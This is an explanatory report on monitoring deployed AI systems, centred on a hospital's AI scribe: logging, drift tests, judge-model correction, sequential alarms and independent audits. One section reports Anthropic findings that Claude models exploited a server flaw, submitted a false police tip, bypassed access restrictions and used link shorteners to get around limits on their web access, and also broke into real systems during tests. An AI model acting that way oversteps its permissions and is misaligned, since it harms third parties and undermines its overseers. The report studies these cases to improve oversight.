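The share of drafts that doctors change falls from 36% to 12% because doctors have stopped reading closely. The drafts are no better, and twice as many errors end up in patients' files. The vendor could still honestly present the fall as a sign that doctors are happier with the product, and they may well be.

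An edit doesn't always mean the draft was wrong. A doctor may add a thought they never said aloud, remove an accurate detail that seems unimportant, or rewrite every sentence in their own style. And a doctor who has forgotten something the patient said will not notice that the draft leaves it out.

Changes to drugs, doses, allergies and the word "no" are more informative than changes to phrasing, and software can separate the two. The time a doctor takes before signing also helps, because a 600-word note can't be read properly in four seconds. But to find the errors that doctors leave in, the hospital has to compare some signed notes with their recordings. If the reviewers also look at the drafts, they can calculate the share of errors that doctors correct, which in this example falls from 60% to 20%. The hospital should track this share separately from the quality of the drafts, because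 a decline calls for changes in how doctors work, whereas bad drafts are a problem for the vendor.

Asking users for their opinion brings in other biases. One participant in the NIST workshops expected people to ignore automatic pop-up surveys, or to answer them only when unhappy. Rao and colleagues cite research indicating that people may not report problems if reporting is too much work or if they don't know they can. Patients are especially likely not to know, although a patient who reads the note may be the only person who can tell that it wrongly lists her brother's illness as hers.

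### What the vendor and the hospital cannot see

Neither the provider (here the vendor, which supplies the system) nor the deployer (the hospital, which uses it) has the whole record.

The vendor knows which version produced a draft, but may never see the signed note if doctors paste the draft into the hospital's record system and edit it there. It usually won't hear about the pharmacist's correction six weeks later. The developer of the underlying language model may know even less. Rao and colleagues cite the 2024 edition of an index of AI companies' transparency, which found that developers don't know how their models are used unless a deployer monitors that use and shares what it learns.

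The hospital sees the corrections but not what happens elsewhere. If a faulty update causes one serious error at each of 40 hospitals, each hospital may treat its error as a one-off. Only the vendor can see all 40, and only if the hospitals report them.

Some use is invisible to both. Workshop participants described employees who have an approved AI tool but use a personal account with another service for some questions. A doctor who dislikes the scribe's drafts might paste the transcript into a chatbot on their own phone, and the resulting note would look like one the doctor had written.

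The simplest remedy is for the vendor to attach to every draft an identifier for the exact combination of model, prompt and settings that produced it. The hospital stores the identifier with the signed note and includes it whenever it reports a serious error. The vendor can then look for other errors with the same identifier, and the hospital can notice unannounced version changes. Participants in the workshops complained that companies have little incentive to report incidents, so the contract should require the vendor to tell all its customers about serious faults promptly, regardless of the legal deadlines for telling regulators.

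### Consent, retention and totals

A complete log of this kind would contain things that patients have told only their doctor, and remarks about relatives who never consented to being included. The details that make the log more useful to an investigator would also make a leak more harmful.

A patient who lets the scribe record a consultation to write the note has not necessarily agreed that the hospital may keep the recording for quality checks, or that the vendor's staff may listen to it. Rao and colleagues cite similar legal obstacles: activity logs may contain personal data that a company cannot lawfully share without consent, and promises to business customers may also block sharing.

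Asking for consent is right, but it makes the sample less representative. Patients may refuse more often when they have come about something sensitive, and they may also speak quietly or indirectly in those consultations, making them harder to transcribe. Suppose 80% of patients agree to a review and 20% refuse, and serious errors appear in 2% of the notes for those who agree and 6% for those who refuse. The true rate is 2.8%, but the reviewers will measure 2%. The hospital can at least count refusals by clinic and type of consultation, which would show where the sample leaves out the most patients without using any recordings.

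Early deletion also limits what an investigator can learn. If the vendor deletes all audio after 30 days and the pharmacist notices a wrong dose after six weeks, nobody can establish what the doctor said. The hospital could keep the draft and the version identifier for years, delete most of the audio quickly, keep a small sample for longer with patients' consent, and save any recording that becomes the subject of a complaint. This protects most patients' privacy and leaves reviewers some recordings to check, though they will usually have none for errors found late.

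Removing names doesn't make a record anonymous, because someone who knows the date, the clinic and a rare diagnosis may be able to identify the patient. Rao and colleagues cite a similar warning about AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves: timestamps and details of an agent's activities could identify its user even if the agent's identification number does not.

Another way to protect people is to analyse conversations only in aggregate. A model summarises each conversation and groups similar ones, and staff see descriptions of the groups but not the conversations. Anthropic's Clio works roughly like this. Such a tool could show a hospital that telephone consultations are increasing, or that many patients have started asking about a new drug.

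Clio's developers acknowledge a trade-off between privacy and detail. An aggregate tool has to hide small groups to protect individuals, but this also hides rare failures. If it displays only groups of at least 50 conversations, the four invented allergies a month will never appear. Monthly totals also can't connect an invented allergy in a patient's March note with its repetition in June. The developers add that Clio can't establish for certain what a user intended, and that patterns from one AI system may not hold for another. A hospital can use totals to learn what kinds of consultation the scribe is handling, but people still need to read some individual notes to check whether they are right.

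### Failures that came to light late

Records are little use if nobody searches them in time. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes four kinds of action that its Claude models took on real websites. The models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, bypassed restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get round limits on their own web access. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact. They occurred in its tests and internal work, not in customers' products, but the websites belonged to others, including US government agencies.

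In the best-known case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to make up and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July it reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and filled in the tip form, writing that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the scene. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the page contained no description of the killer. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not prohibited submitting forms.

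Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). Anthropic says it told them on 8 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable". Their website had marked the tip as spam, so it never reached the staff who would have assessed it.

Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police had the tip in the site's records but did not know about it until Anthropic told them. The model had left the name and contact fields empty, so the form did not show that the tip came from Anthropic's model. Anthropic had evidence of what its model had done but did not find it for ten weeks. A hospital and its vendor can easily end up in the same position, where the hospital has a bad note and the vendor has the log that explains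 it.

A monitor that looked only for the actions on Anthropic's list of prohibitions would probably have missed the tip, since submitting a form was not on the list. Anthropic has since built tools that blocked all of the described cases in testing. But those were known failures, and the modified Whisper model showed how little such a test can indicate about new ones. Anthropic also switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. This is a stronger precaution because it doesn't depend on predicting what a model will do.

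Failures can be hard to find even when records of them exist. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes tests of hacking skills in which Claude was told it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given it access. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents in which Claude had broken into real systems. The search missed a set of transcripts from tests with internet access. Staff found these in August while collecting material for METR, an outside evaluator, and discovered a fourth incident, from January.

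Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A simple scan picked out the 9.2 million that contained signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. This review found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious. If Anthropic had deleted its transcripts after six months, it could not have found the January incident in August.

The first search would probably have been easier if every transcript had recorded whether the model could reach the internet. That field would have to come from the network itself, because the tests' intended settings were wrong. Likewise, the scribe's version identifier should come from the server that produced the draft. A record of the version the vendor meant to run would not show a fault like Anthropic's misrouted requests in 2025.

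### Records that the developer does not control

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus while children get on or off, so Waymo's driverless taxis have to recognise a stopped bus from camera images and other sensor data. In September 2025, a television station in Atlanta broadcast video of a Waymo taxi driving around a stopped bus. Michigan Public (2025) reports that the US road safety regulator opened an investigation in October after a media report, and that the school district in Austin, Texas, later listed 19 cases of its own.

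Waymo wrote to the Austin district on 5 November that it had made software updates. Five of the 19 cases occurred after that letter, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. On 10 December, Waymo notified the regulator of a recall of 3,067 vehicles, in practice another software update. The violations continued, and *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026) put the Austin total at 24 by 20 January. Education Week (2026) gives 23 and reports that a federal accident investigation began on 23 January.

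Waymo may have noticed some of these cases itself, since its cars record what they do. But the district could use the cameras on its buses to check Waymo's assurances without relying on Waymo's data. Pharmacists and patients who read their notes can give a hospital a similar independent check, if the hospital collects what they find.

The district could not calculate a failure rate, though, because it knew how often the taxis had passed its buses illegally but probably not how often they had stopped correctly. Waymo was better placed to know that. The five violations after the November letter prove that the updates did not solve the problem, but not whether they helped. If the taxis had met twice as many buses in those weeks as before, the same number of violations would mean that the rate had halved.

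One of the January cases also shows why a log has to include what people did. NTSB's preliminary investigation report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes a Waymo taxi that stopped for a school bus in Austin on 12 January and sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered no, although the bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out, and the taxi drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody crashed.

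The exchange with the remote worker shows that the taxi stopped, and that a person's mistake then contributed to the violation. A log with only the taxi's position and speed would make this look like another case of software failing to stop for buses. Engineers might respond to the mistake by changing what the worker sees, or by not letting a single answer override the taxi's cautious behavior. When the NTSB released this account in March 2026, it had not determined the probable cause and was still investigating the other Austin cases.

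### Does monitoring work?

There is surprisingly little evidence about how well monitoring methods detect real problems. Of the 94 sources that Naveed and colleagues reviewed, 78 present a monitoring approach or tool. They report these kinds of evaluation:

| Evaluation | Sources | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No formal evaluation | 45 | 58% |
| Offline or in controlled conditions | 24 | 31% |
| In live production | 9 | 12% |

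The evidence is especially thin for generative AI. Most of it comes from outside academic research and includes many claims by vendors about their own products. An earlier review of monitoring in healthcare, cited by Naveed and colleagues, found few empirical studies and little practical guidance.

Monitoring may still work, since a company may use a method successfully for years without publishing an evaluation. Several of the records proposed here are useful even without one, such as version identifiers, which show which version of a system produced an output. But a hospital has little basis for trusting a vendor's promise that its dashboard will detect a decline in quality, and should ask to see which declines it has detected so far.

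The hospital also has to budget for staff, because alerts will not protect patients if nobody reads them. Naveed and colleagues found that tools have largely automated observing a system, detecting problems and sending alerts, but people still do much of the work of setting up the monitoring, investigating alerts and deciding how to respond.

A hospital can test its monitoring without risk to patients by damaging copies of its records from the past six months. For example, it could delete one important sentence from 2% of the copied drafts from the fourth month onwards. Reviewers who don't know about the change would then sample and grade these copies among their usual work. If they don't raise the alarm until the sixth month, the hospital has learned roughly how long a real fault of that size could go unnoticed, and can decide whether to pay for a larger sample.

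## How to tell from monitoring data that quality has changed

Suppose the hospital has kept these records since March and wants to know in September whether the scribe's notes have got worse. Software can compare the recordings from the two months without a clinician's help, but this shows only whether the inputs have changed. To learn whether the notes are worse, somebody has to estimate how many contain errors in each month and judge whether the difference is larger than chance would explain.

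### Comparing the inputs of two periods

The bank can track each field on its form, but a recording has no fields. Software therefore first converts the recording or its transcript into an embedding, a list of often several hundred numbers. Similar inputs have embeddings that are close together. A two-sample test then checks whether the embeddings from two periods differ by more than chance would explain.

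One common measure is the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. It starts from a similarity score k(a, b), which is 1 for identical embeddings and falls towards 0 as they move apart. *Failing Loudly* (2018), a comparison of drift tests, uses k(a, b) = exp(−d²/σ), where d is the distance between a and b, and σ is the median distance in the data. If x stands for the March recordings and y for the September ones, then

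MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y)

If nothing has changed, a March recording resembles a September recording about as much as it resembles another from March, and MMD² is close to zero. If the average similarity is 0.60 within each month but 0.55 between them, MMD² is 0.10 (0.60 + 0.60 − 2 × 0.55). To test whether 0.10 is large, the hospital can randomly split all the recordings into two groups and recalculate MMD², repeating this 999 times, for example. If only three of the splits give 0.10 or more, the difference between the months is unlikely to be due to chance.

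The other approach is to train a classifier to guess which of two months a recording comes from, then test it on new recordings. If the months are alike, it will be right about half the time. On 1,000 new recordings, 500 from each month, chance alone would rarely produce an accuracy above about 53%. Staff can also listen to the recordings it classified with the most confidence, which may show what changed.

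Both methods can detect only changes that the embedding captures. An embedding of the transcript captures what people talked about, but not the hiss of a new microphone.

Drift detectors also need a lot of data. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, tested them on chest X-rays from a hospital group in Ontario. Their most sensitive method detected a 40% increase in male patients when it had 4,000 images per period, but never came close to detecting it with 500. A small clinic might need months to collect 4,000 recordings.

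### Drift without harm, and harm without drift

The Ontario X-rays include the first wave of COVID-19, which changed who came to hospital and what their lungs looked like. The drift detector detected this change after a delay, but the average AUC of the model that read the X-rays hardly changed. Similarly, an AI scribe may process far more conversations about coughs in January than in July and write equally good notes in both months.

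Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, built a case in which drift could not do harm. They altered the numbers inside two X-ray classifiers, but only in ways that have no effect on the final layer, so all 18 outputs stayed the same. A drift test on the internal numbers flagged drift all six times, while a test on the outputs never did.

Testing outputs isn't always better, though. When Badea and colleagues altered the images, the average change in predicted probabilities was the best guide to harm if harm meant less accurate probabilities, but an internal signal was the best guide if harm meant worse ranking of cases. Neither model was very accurate on these images to begin with, so the exact figures may not apply to a more accurate product.

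Quality can also fall while the inputs stay the same. If the vendor adds an instruction to keep notes short, the scribe may start to omit symptoms, but a test for changes in the recordings will not detect this. The same is true if the hospital adopts a new standard for its notes.

A drift alarm is therefore a good reason to read some extra notes. The absence of one is not a reason to read fewer.

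### Correcting a judge model's count

The hospital could have a judge model grade every note, but the judge's count can be badly wrong when errors are rare. Suppose it flags 80% of notes that contain a serious error (its sensitivity) and passes 97% of notes that don't (its specificity). If 1% of notes are bad, it flags

0.80 × 1% + 0.03 × 99% ≈ 3.8%

Nearly four fifths of the flagged notes contain no error. The share of notes flagged also responds weakly to real change, rising only to 4.5% if the true error rate doubles to 2%.

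If the hospital knows the judge's sensitivity and specificity, it can work backwards with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here that gives 0.0077 / 0.77, or 1%. This estimate depends heavily on the specificity. If the hospital believes the specificity is 98% when it is really 97%, the formula gives 2.3%. If it believes 96%, the formula gives a negative error rate. Few people know a judge's specificity that precisely. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), for example, a judge model passed 91 of 94 negative cases, or 96.8%, which is compatible with a true specificity anywhere from about 91% to 99%. That range is narrow enough for measuring something common, but too wide for measuring an error rate of 1%.

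The denominator measures how good the judge is, from 0 for guessing to 1 for perfection, and the formula becomes unstable as the denominator approaches 0. The denominator can also differ between the products the judge grades. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had one judge grade two models' answers to biology questions. The denominator was 0.38 for one model and 0.09 for the other. When Fiedler applied one set of judge error rates to both models, the comparison could favor the wrong model with high confidence. A hospital that has measured its judge's error rates on one version of the scribe therefore needs to measure them again on the next.

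### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference avoids estimating sensitivity and specificity. Clinicians read a random sample of the notes that the judge has graded, and the hospital subtracts the judge's average error on that sample from its count on all the notes:

estimate = judge's rate on all notes − (judge's rate on the sample − clinicians' rate on the sample)

Suppose the judge flags 3.8% of 50,000 notes. On 1,000 notes that clinicians also read, the judge flags 4.0% and the clinicians flag 1.2%, so the judge overcounts by 2.8 percentage points. Subtracting that from 3.8% gives a corrected estimate of 1.0% for the 50,000 notes.

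This estimate is less precise than the clinicians' 1.2%, even though it draws on 50,000 notes instead of 1,000. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives formulas for the uncertainty of these methods. The table applies them to this example, assuming a true rate of 1%. The standard error is the typical size of the error due to chance, and a 95% interval extends about two standard errors either side of the estimate.

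| How the hospital uses 1,000 clinician readings | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Clinicians' count alone | 0.31 points |
| Correction formula, with 50,000 judged notes | 0.72 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, with 50,000 judged notes | 0.56 points |
| The same, with the judge's weight reduced to 0.2 | 0.29 points |
| Clinicians read 250 flagged and 750 unflagged notes | 0.19 points |

The estimate of 1.0% therefore has a margin of about 1.1 points either way, so the true error rate could be anywhere from almost zero to about twice the estimate. The margin is this wide because the judge and the clinicians disagree on about 3% of notes, and the hospital has to estimate the effect of those disagreements from the same 1,000 notes. The disagreements are also more common than the errors the hospital is trying to count. If the judge wrongly flagged one good note in 1,000 instead of 30, the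 standard error would fall to about 0.18 points.

The fourth row is a refinement that starts from the clinicians' count and lets the judge adjust it only partly:

estimate = clinicians' rate on the sample + weight × (judge's rate on all notes − judge's rate on the sample)

A weight of 1 gives the original method and a weight of 0 ignores the judge. The best weight here is about 0.2, which gives an estimate of 1.16%. The gain over the clinicians' count alone is small, equivalent to about 190 more readings. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that even the weighted method can do worse than human grades alone, because the hospital has to estimate the best weight from the same small sample. Mani and colleagues work at Abridge, which makes an AI scribe.

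In the last row, the hospital uses the judge to choose which notes clinicians read. The flagged notes are under 4% of the total but contain 80% of the errors, so clinicians read more of them than a random sample would include, and the hospital then weights each group by its share of all notes. This is the most efficient use of the clinicians' time, although the estimate depends on the one or two errors they can expect to find among the 750 unflagged notes. Clinicians still have to read those notes because they are the hospital's only evidence about what the judge misses.

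### How many notes to read

To detect a change, the hospital has to compare two estimates, each with its own uncertainty. For error rates p₁ and p₂, the number of notes that clinicians must read in each period is about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 7.85 is based on the conventional 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed (the significance level) and 80% chance of detecting a rise from p₁ to p₂ (the power).

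| Rise in error rate | Notes to read in each period |
|---|---|
| 0.1% to 0.2% | about 23,500 |
| 1% to 1.5% | about 7,700 |
| 1% to 2% | about 2,300 |
| 1% to 3% | about 770 |
| 1% to 5% | about 280 |

Reading 2,300 notes at ten minutes each takes about 380 hours. A hospital that reads 200 a month would need almost a year to detect a doubling of the rate, and would still miss it one time in five. If the hospital already knew the original rate precisely, it would need only about 1,000 notes from the new period, so a large baseline is worth spending money on when the scribe is new.

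Comparing the old and new versions on the same recordings can reduce the number further, because differences between patients no longer obscure the result. But this detects only changes in the product, not in patients or doctors.

### Why daily checks cause false alarms

Rather than wait a year, the hospital might rerun the test every morning and act the first time it shows a significant rise. But the 5% false-alarm rate applies to a single test at a sample size fixed in advance. With thirty separate tests on fresh data, the chance of at least one false alarm is 79%. If each test instead adds a day's notes to the earlier ones, the tests share data and the chance grows more slowly, but *Always Valid Inference* (2015) explains that it eventually reaches 100%.

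Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, evaluated a common industry check that reruns an ordinary test on a rolling window each time a new result arrives. The check raised false alarms on 75% of data streams in which nothing had changed.

Sequential tests solve the problem by keeping a running score that can be checked at any time. Suppose the normal error rate is 1% and the hospital wants to detect a rise to 2%. The score starts at 1. A bad note is twice as likely at the higher rate, so each one multiplies the score by 2. A good note is slightly less likely, so each one multiplies the score by 0.98/0.99, or about 0.99. The hospital raises the alarm if the score reaches 20.

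If the error rate is still 1%, the average multiplier is exactly 1:

0.01 × 2 + 0.99 × (0.98/0.99) = 1

The score therefore does not grow on average. A theorem Jean Ville published in 1939 then guarantees that the chance it ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20, however often people check it. For a false-alarm rate of at most α, the threshold is 1/α. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes a monitor that uses the same rule to stop a language model partway through a task that is going wrong.

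If the rate has risen to 2%, this test needs roughly 800 notes on average to raise the alarm, or four months at 200 a month. It would detect a larger rise sooner. The guarantee depends on the normal rate of 1% being right, so a hospital that is unsure of that figure should set it a little high.

While quality holds steady, the score usually shrinks, and after a good year it may be below a thousandth. A decline that starts then would take about 2,700 notes to detect. The usual remedy, which Page proposed in 1954, is to stop the score from falling below 1. The hospital then loses the lifetime guarantee, because a false alarm will eventually happen, but it can choose a threshold that makes false alarms rare, such as one every five years. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) treats the monitoring of language models as this kind of trade-off between false alarms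 and slow detection.

When the grades come from a judge model, an alarm may also mean that the judge has changed. Li proposes keeping a fixed set of outputs that people have already graded and having the judge regrade some of them at regular intervals. Changes to the scribe can't affect these old notes, so if the judge's grades for them change, the judge has changed. In Li's tests, this method identified an unannounced change of judge version in all 60 runs and never attributed it to the product. After a change to the judge's instructions, the method was correct in 110 of 120 runs.

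### How large a drop to tolerate

A statistically significant change may be too small to matter, so the hospital also has to decide how large a drop it cares about. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* that monitoring in medicine should consist of formal tests with known error rates. They cite a review that found only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the FDA had a plan for surveillance after release, and they describe current checks as mostly manual and sporadic.

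One proposal is to test first for a change in the data and then, if there is one, for a fall in performance. The performance tests use two limits, the largest tolerable drop from performance before release and a minimum that the system must always meet. If 99% of an AI scribe's notes are acceptable before release, a hospital might tolerate a drop of half a percentage point and set the minimum at 98%.

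If the hospital tested performance only after a change in the data, it would miss the effect of the vendor's new instruction to keep notes short, because Dolin and colleagues' data tests compare inputs and correct answers, and the instruction changes neither. The hospital should therefore test performance regularly, even when the data seem unchanged.

The system also passes both performance tests unless there is strong evidence that it isn't working well. A hospital that reads 20 notes a month will almost never have strong evidence, so its scribe will keep passing. It would be safer to pass the scribe only when the hospital has read enough notes to show that the error rate is below the limit.

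Dolin and colleagues deliberately exclude generative systems such as language models, which they say bring further problems that their framework "does not yet cover", including changing prompts, variable outputs and invented content. Much of the statistics still applies to an AI scribe once clinicians have graded its notes as acceptable or not, but grading takes effort and clinicians often disagree about what is acceptable.

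### Problems that develop over a conversation

Most monitors grade one output at a time, but some failures appear only over a whole conversation. For example, a chatbot that tells a lonely user once that it enjoys their company may do no harm, but it may do harm if it says this every evening and discourages them from seeing friends.

A company can't tell from its logs whether a user has come to harm. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (Akpinar, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a study by Microsoft staff, therefore looks for eight chatbot behaviours that could contribute to harm, such as claiming to have emotions or presenting the chatbot as a substitute for human relationships. A lightweight classifier screens every reply, and a judge model examines only the suspicious ones. On human-labelled replies, 86% of the system's detections were correct and it found 76% of the cases, averaged over the eight behaviours.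 On a sample of ordinary ChatGPT conversations, screening cut calls to the judge by 97%.

They then applied it to 705 conversations from a study of users with delusions. After a reply with one of these behaviours, the next reply was 3.6 to 7.3 times as likely as an average reply to show the same one. This doesn't establish that conversations get worse as they go on, because the detections would cluster in the same way if some users brought out such behaviour all the time and others never did. Akpinar and colleagues say that separate long-term studies are needed to find out which patterns predict harm.

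Checking replies one at a time and adding up the results also can't reveal a fault that lies only in how the replies relate to each other. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied a chatbot that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. In one test, a customer asked for the total, asked two questions about caffeine, and then said to confirm the order. A monitor can't judge the chatbot's reply without seeing what the chatbot had offered three messages earlier. The automated check flagged none of 100 test conversations, in which people confirmed 23 distinct faults. Because the check raised no flags, no formula could have corrected its count.

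The judge model did, however, comment on a suspected bug in 125 of a set of 220 conversations. But its scoring form had no category for a wrong order, so it filed nearly all such problems under "brand voice". The check that could block a release did not use the judge's scores. It responded only to crashes and a few fixed rules.

For an AI scribe, a patient's series of notes is the equivalent of a long conversation. Later notes can repeat an allergy that the scribe invented in an earlier one, so reviewers should sometimes read several notes in a row to catch such errors.

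### Late reports and altered outcomes

Error reports arrive late, which makes the most recent month look best. Suppose half of the reports from pharmacists and patients arrive within 30 days of a note, and the rest over the next five months. If the hospital counts 12 reports about March notes and 6 about August notes, the August notes may be no better. The hospital should compare only the reports that arrived within 30 days of each note.

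When correct answers take months to arrive, Kore and colleagues suggest using drift detection to decide when to pay for extra grading. This is sensible, as long as the hospital also grades some notes when there is no alarm. Dolin and colleagues discuss substitutes for the missing answers, such as billing codes, but warn that these can also become less reliable over time.

In other cases the outcome is recorded, but people have changed it by acting on the model's output. Suppose a model flags 100 patients as likely to return to hospital, and 40 of them would return without help. Nurses visit all 100 and prevent 20 of the returns. The model now appears to have been right about only 20 patients, although it is as accurate as before and more useful. Retraining or removing it because of this would be a mistake. Leaving some flagged patients without a visit would allow a fair comparison, but this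 is hard to justify when the visits help.

Relying on automated scores can also make it hard to tell whether they still work. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, considers a company that releases product changes based on automated scores, without an experiment on users. The company no longer measures how those changes affect users, so it can't notice if high scores stop predicting good results. Schultzberg recommends still running a full experiment on a random share of the changes that pass. A hospital can do the equivalent at lower cost by having clinicians read some of the notes that the judge has passed.

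### Small groups and too many alarms

Suppose 2% of consultations involve an interpreter, and a new version raises the error rate for those from 3% to 20% while the rate for the others stays at 3%. The overall rate rises from 3% to 3.34%. Clinicians would have to read about 42,000 notes from each period, before and after the change, to detect that rise. If they sampled consultations with an interpreter separately, they would need only about 50 from each period.

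In an experiment by Li, quality declined mildly on one topic only. A monitor that pooled all topics never detected the decline, but separate monitors for each topic did. Averages over different tasks can also mislead. When Kore and colleagues changed the mix of hospital sites, overall scores moved by less than 3%, but scores for individual diseases moved more.

The hospital can't monitor every group at the usual 5% level, though, because each group adds to the chance of a false alarm. With 20 groups, it can divide the 5% among them, which raises the threshold of the sequential test from 20 to 400. Detection then takes about twice as long in each group, so the hospital should choose a few groups it has a specific reason to worry about, such as patients with speech disorders.

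False alarms waste clinicians' time and make them more likely to ignore correct alerts. If the judge flags 3.8% of 20,000 notes a month, clinicians get about 750 alerts, of which 590 are wrong. Reading them all takes 125 hours. When four in five alerts are wrong, staff will tend to dismiss the correct ones too, a problem known as alarm fatigue. The hospital can reduce alarm fatigue by sending clinicians only a sample of the flagged notes for measurement, and by reserving urgent alerts for errors that could hurt someone soon, such as a changed dose.

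### What each alarm should trigger

An alarm is useful only if somebody has decided beforehand what happens next. In Zhang and colleagues' chatbot, the judge's comments led to nothing because no rule connected them to a decision. The hospital could agree on rules like these with its vendor before the scribe goes into use:

| Evidence | Response |
|---|---|
| The inputs have drifted, or the judge flags more notes than usual | Review: clinicians read an extra batch within a week |
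| Clinicians confirm more errors in one kind of consultation | Restriction: doctors write their own notes for those consultations |
| Clinicians confirm more errors soon after a new version | Rollback to the previous version |
| The scribe invents a drug or allergy, and does it again when the vendor reruns the recording | Restriction or rollback the same day |

A serious error that the vendor can reproduce is a known fault, so the hospital doesn't have to estimate how often it occurs before protecting patients from it.

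In the other cases, the strength of evidence required should depend on how much effort or disruption the response involves and how much harm a delay could do. An extra review takes little effort, so a weak signal is enough to justify one. At 20,000 notes a month, a rise in the error rate from 1% to 2% produces 200 more bad notes every month. A hospital that reads 200 notes a month and waits for statistical significance at the conventional 5% level would let more than 2,000 of these additional bad notes through before it acted. If the vendor can restore the old version in an hour, it makes sense to roll back on much weaker evidence and investigate afterwards.

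Before rolling back, the hospital should have the judge regrade its fixed set of old notes, which takes minutes, and check the version identifiers. Rollback won't help if the judge has changed, the clinic has new microphones, or doctors have stopped reading the drafts. It can also bring back faults the new version fixed.

The hospital also needs a rule for lifting a restriction, because a few weeks without reported problems prove very little. Suppose it will allow the scribe back into telephone consultations only if fewer than 3% of its notes there contain a serious error. Clinicians could read 500 new notes, which would take about 83 hours, and approve the scribe if they find serious errors in no more than eight. A scribe with a true error rate of 3% would pass this test about 4% of the time, and one with a rate of 1% would pass about 93% of the time.

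## Independent validation and the duties set by law

Independent validation is done by people who did not build the system and do not gain from its approval. The vendor and the hospital may both want the scribe to pass, because the vendor wants to keep the contract and the manager who chose the scribe may not want to tell the board that it was a mistake.

An outsider can test the scribe on recordings the vendor has never used, which matters even if the vendor is honest. Suppose the vendor tries 20 versions of its prompt on the same 500 recordings and keeps the one that produces the most acceptable notes. If every version has a true acceptable-note rate of 90%, and their errors are unrelated, the winner will score about 92.5% by luck. On new recordings, its score will fall to about 90%.

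An outsider may also judge quality differently. Reviewers who have read hundreds of one vendor's notes can get used to recurring problems, such as missing family history, and stop counting them as faults. Someone with no stake in approval also has less reason to pass a borderline note.

People often call a test independent when only part of it is.

| Independence of | What it requires | What can happen without it |
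|---|---|---|
| Staff | Reviewers do not build, sell or manage the product | They excuse borderline notes |
| Data | The reviewers choose the inputs and run the product themselves | The vendor picks easy recordings, or submits the best of several tries |
| Funding | The reviewers' income does not depend on a pass | Strict reviewers lose customers |
| Publication | The reviewers can publish a bad result | Buyers see only the good ones |

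The Veterans Health Administration's comparison of 11 AI scribes had independent raters and recordings, but the researchers' contracts limited what they could say about individual vendors. Physicians judged OpenEvidence blind, but the questions came from OpenEvidence's own users. Outsiders who can't see a company's data can sometimes use public collections of chatbot conversations instead.

### The Ontario audit

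Supply Ontario's test of AI scribes, which used two simulated recordings, was partly independent. It found serious faults, but the agency still approved the products. The Auditor General of Ontario reported on the test in May 2026. The auditors read the comments that medical professionals from two health organisations, OntarioMD and Ontario Health, had made on the vendors' notes during the procurement, but did not test any scribes themselves. All 20 approved vendors had submitted notes with inaccuracies.

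| Fault | Approved vendors, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed | 12 |
| Made something up | 9 |
| Missed key details of the patient's mental health in at least one note | 17 |
| Missed such details in both notes | 6 |

Some of the fabrications were in the treatment plan, such as a referral for therapy or an order for blood tests that nobody had mentioned. Others were findings that were not in the recordings, such as "no masses found" or a statement that the patient was anxious.

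These errors had little effect because accuracy was worth only 20 of the 530 points, or 4%. The approved vendors averaged 12 of the 20. A presence in Ontario was worth 159 points, or 30%. A vendor needed 371 points in total but no minimum on any criterion, so it could have scored zero for accuracy, security and bias controls and still received up to 437 points.

The evaluators also did not watch the vendors produce the notes. Supply Ontario sent the vendors the recordings, and they returned the notes with a signed statement that nobody had edited them. The auditors point out that a vendor could have processed each recording several times. Suppose a scribe has a 40% chance of making a serious error in each note, and the errors vary independently from one run to the next. If the vendor runs two recordings once each, both notes will be free of serious errors 36% of the time. If it runs each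 recording five times and submits the best note for each, the figure rises to 98%. The auditors did not report that any vendor had done this, and the number of errors suggests that it was not common.

Security checks also relied on the vendors' word. Eleven of the 20 vendors submitted no outside audit report or certificate, and the evaluators accepted the vendors' confirmation that patient data would stay in Canada. Doctors who use scribes argue in Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run, Supply Ontario has lessons* that this reliance on unverified claims was the audit's most important finding, more important than the invented content that made the headlines. They have a good case, because a buyer can plan for errors it knows about, but unverified claims leave it unsure what else is wrong.

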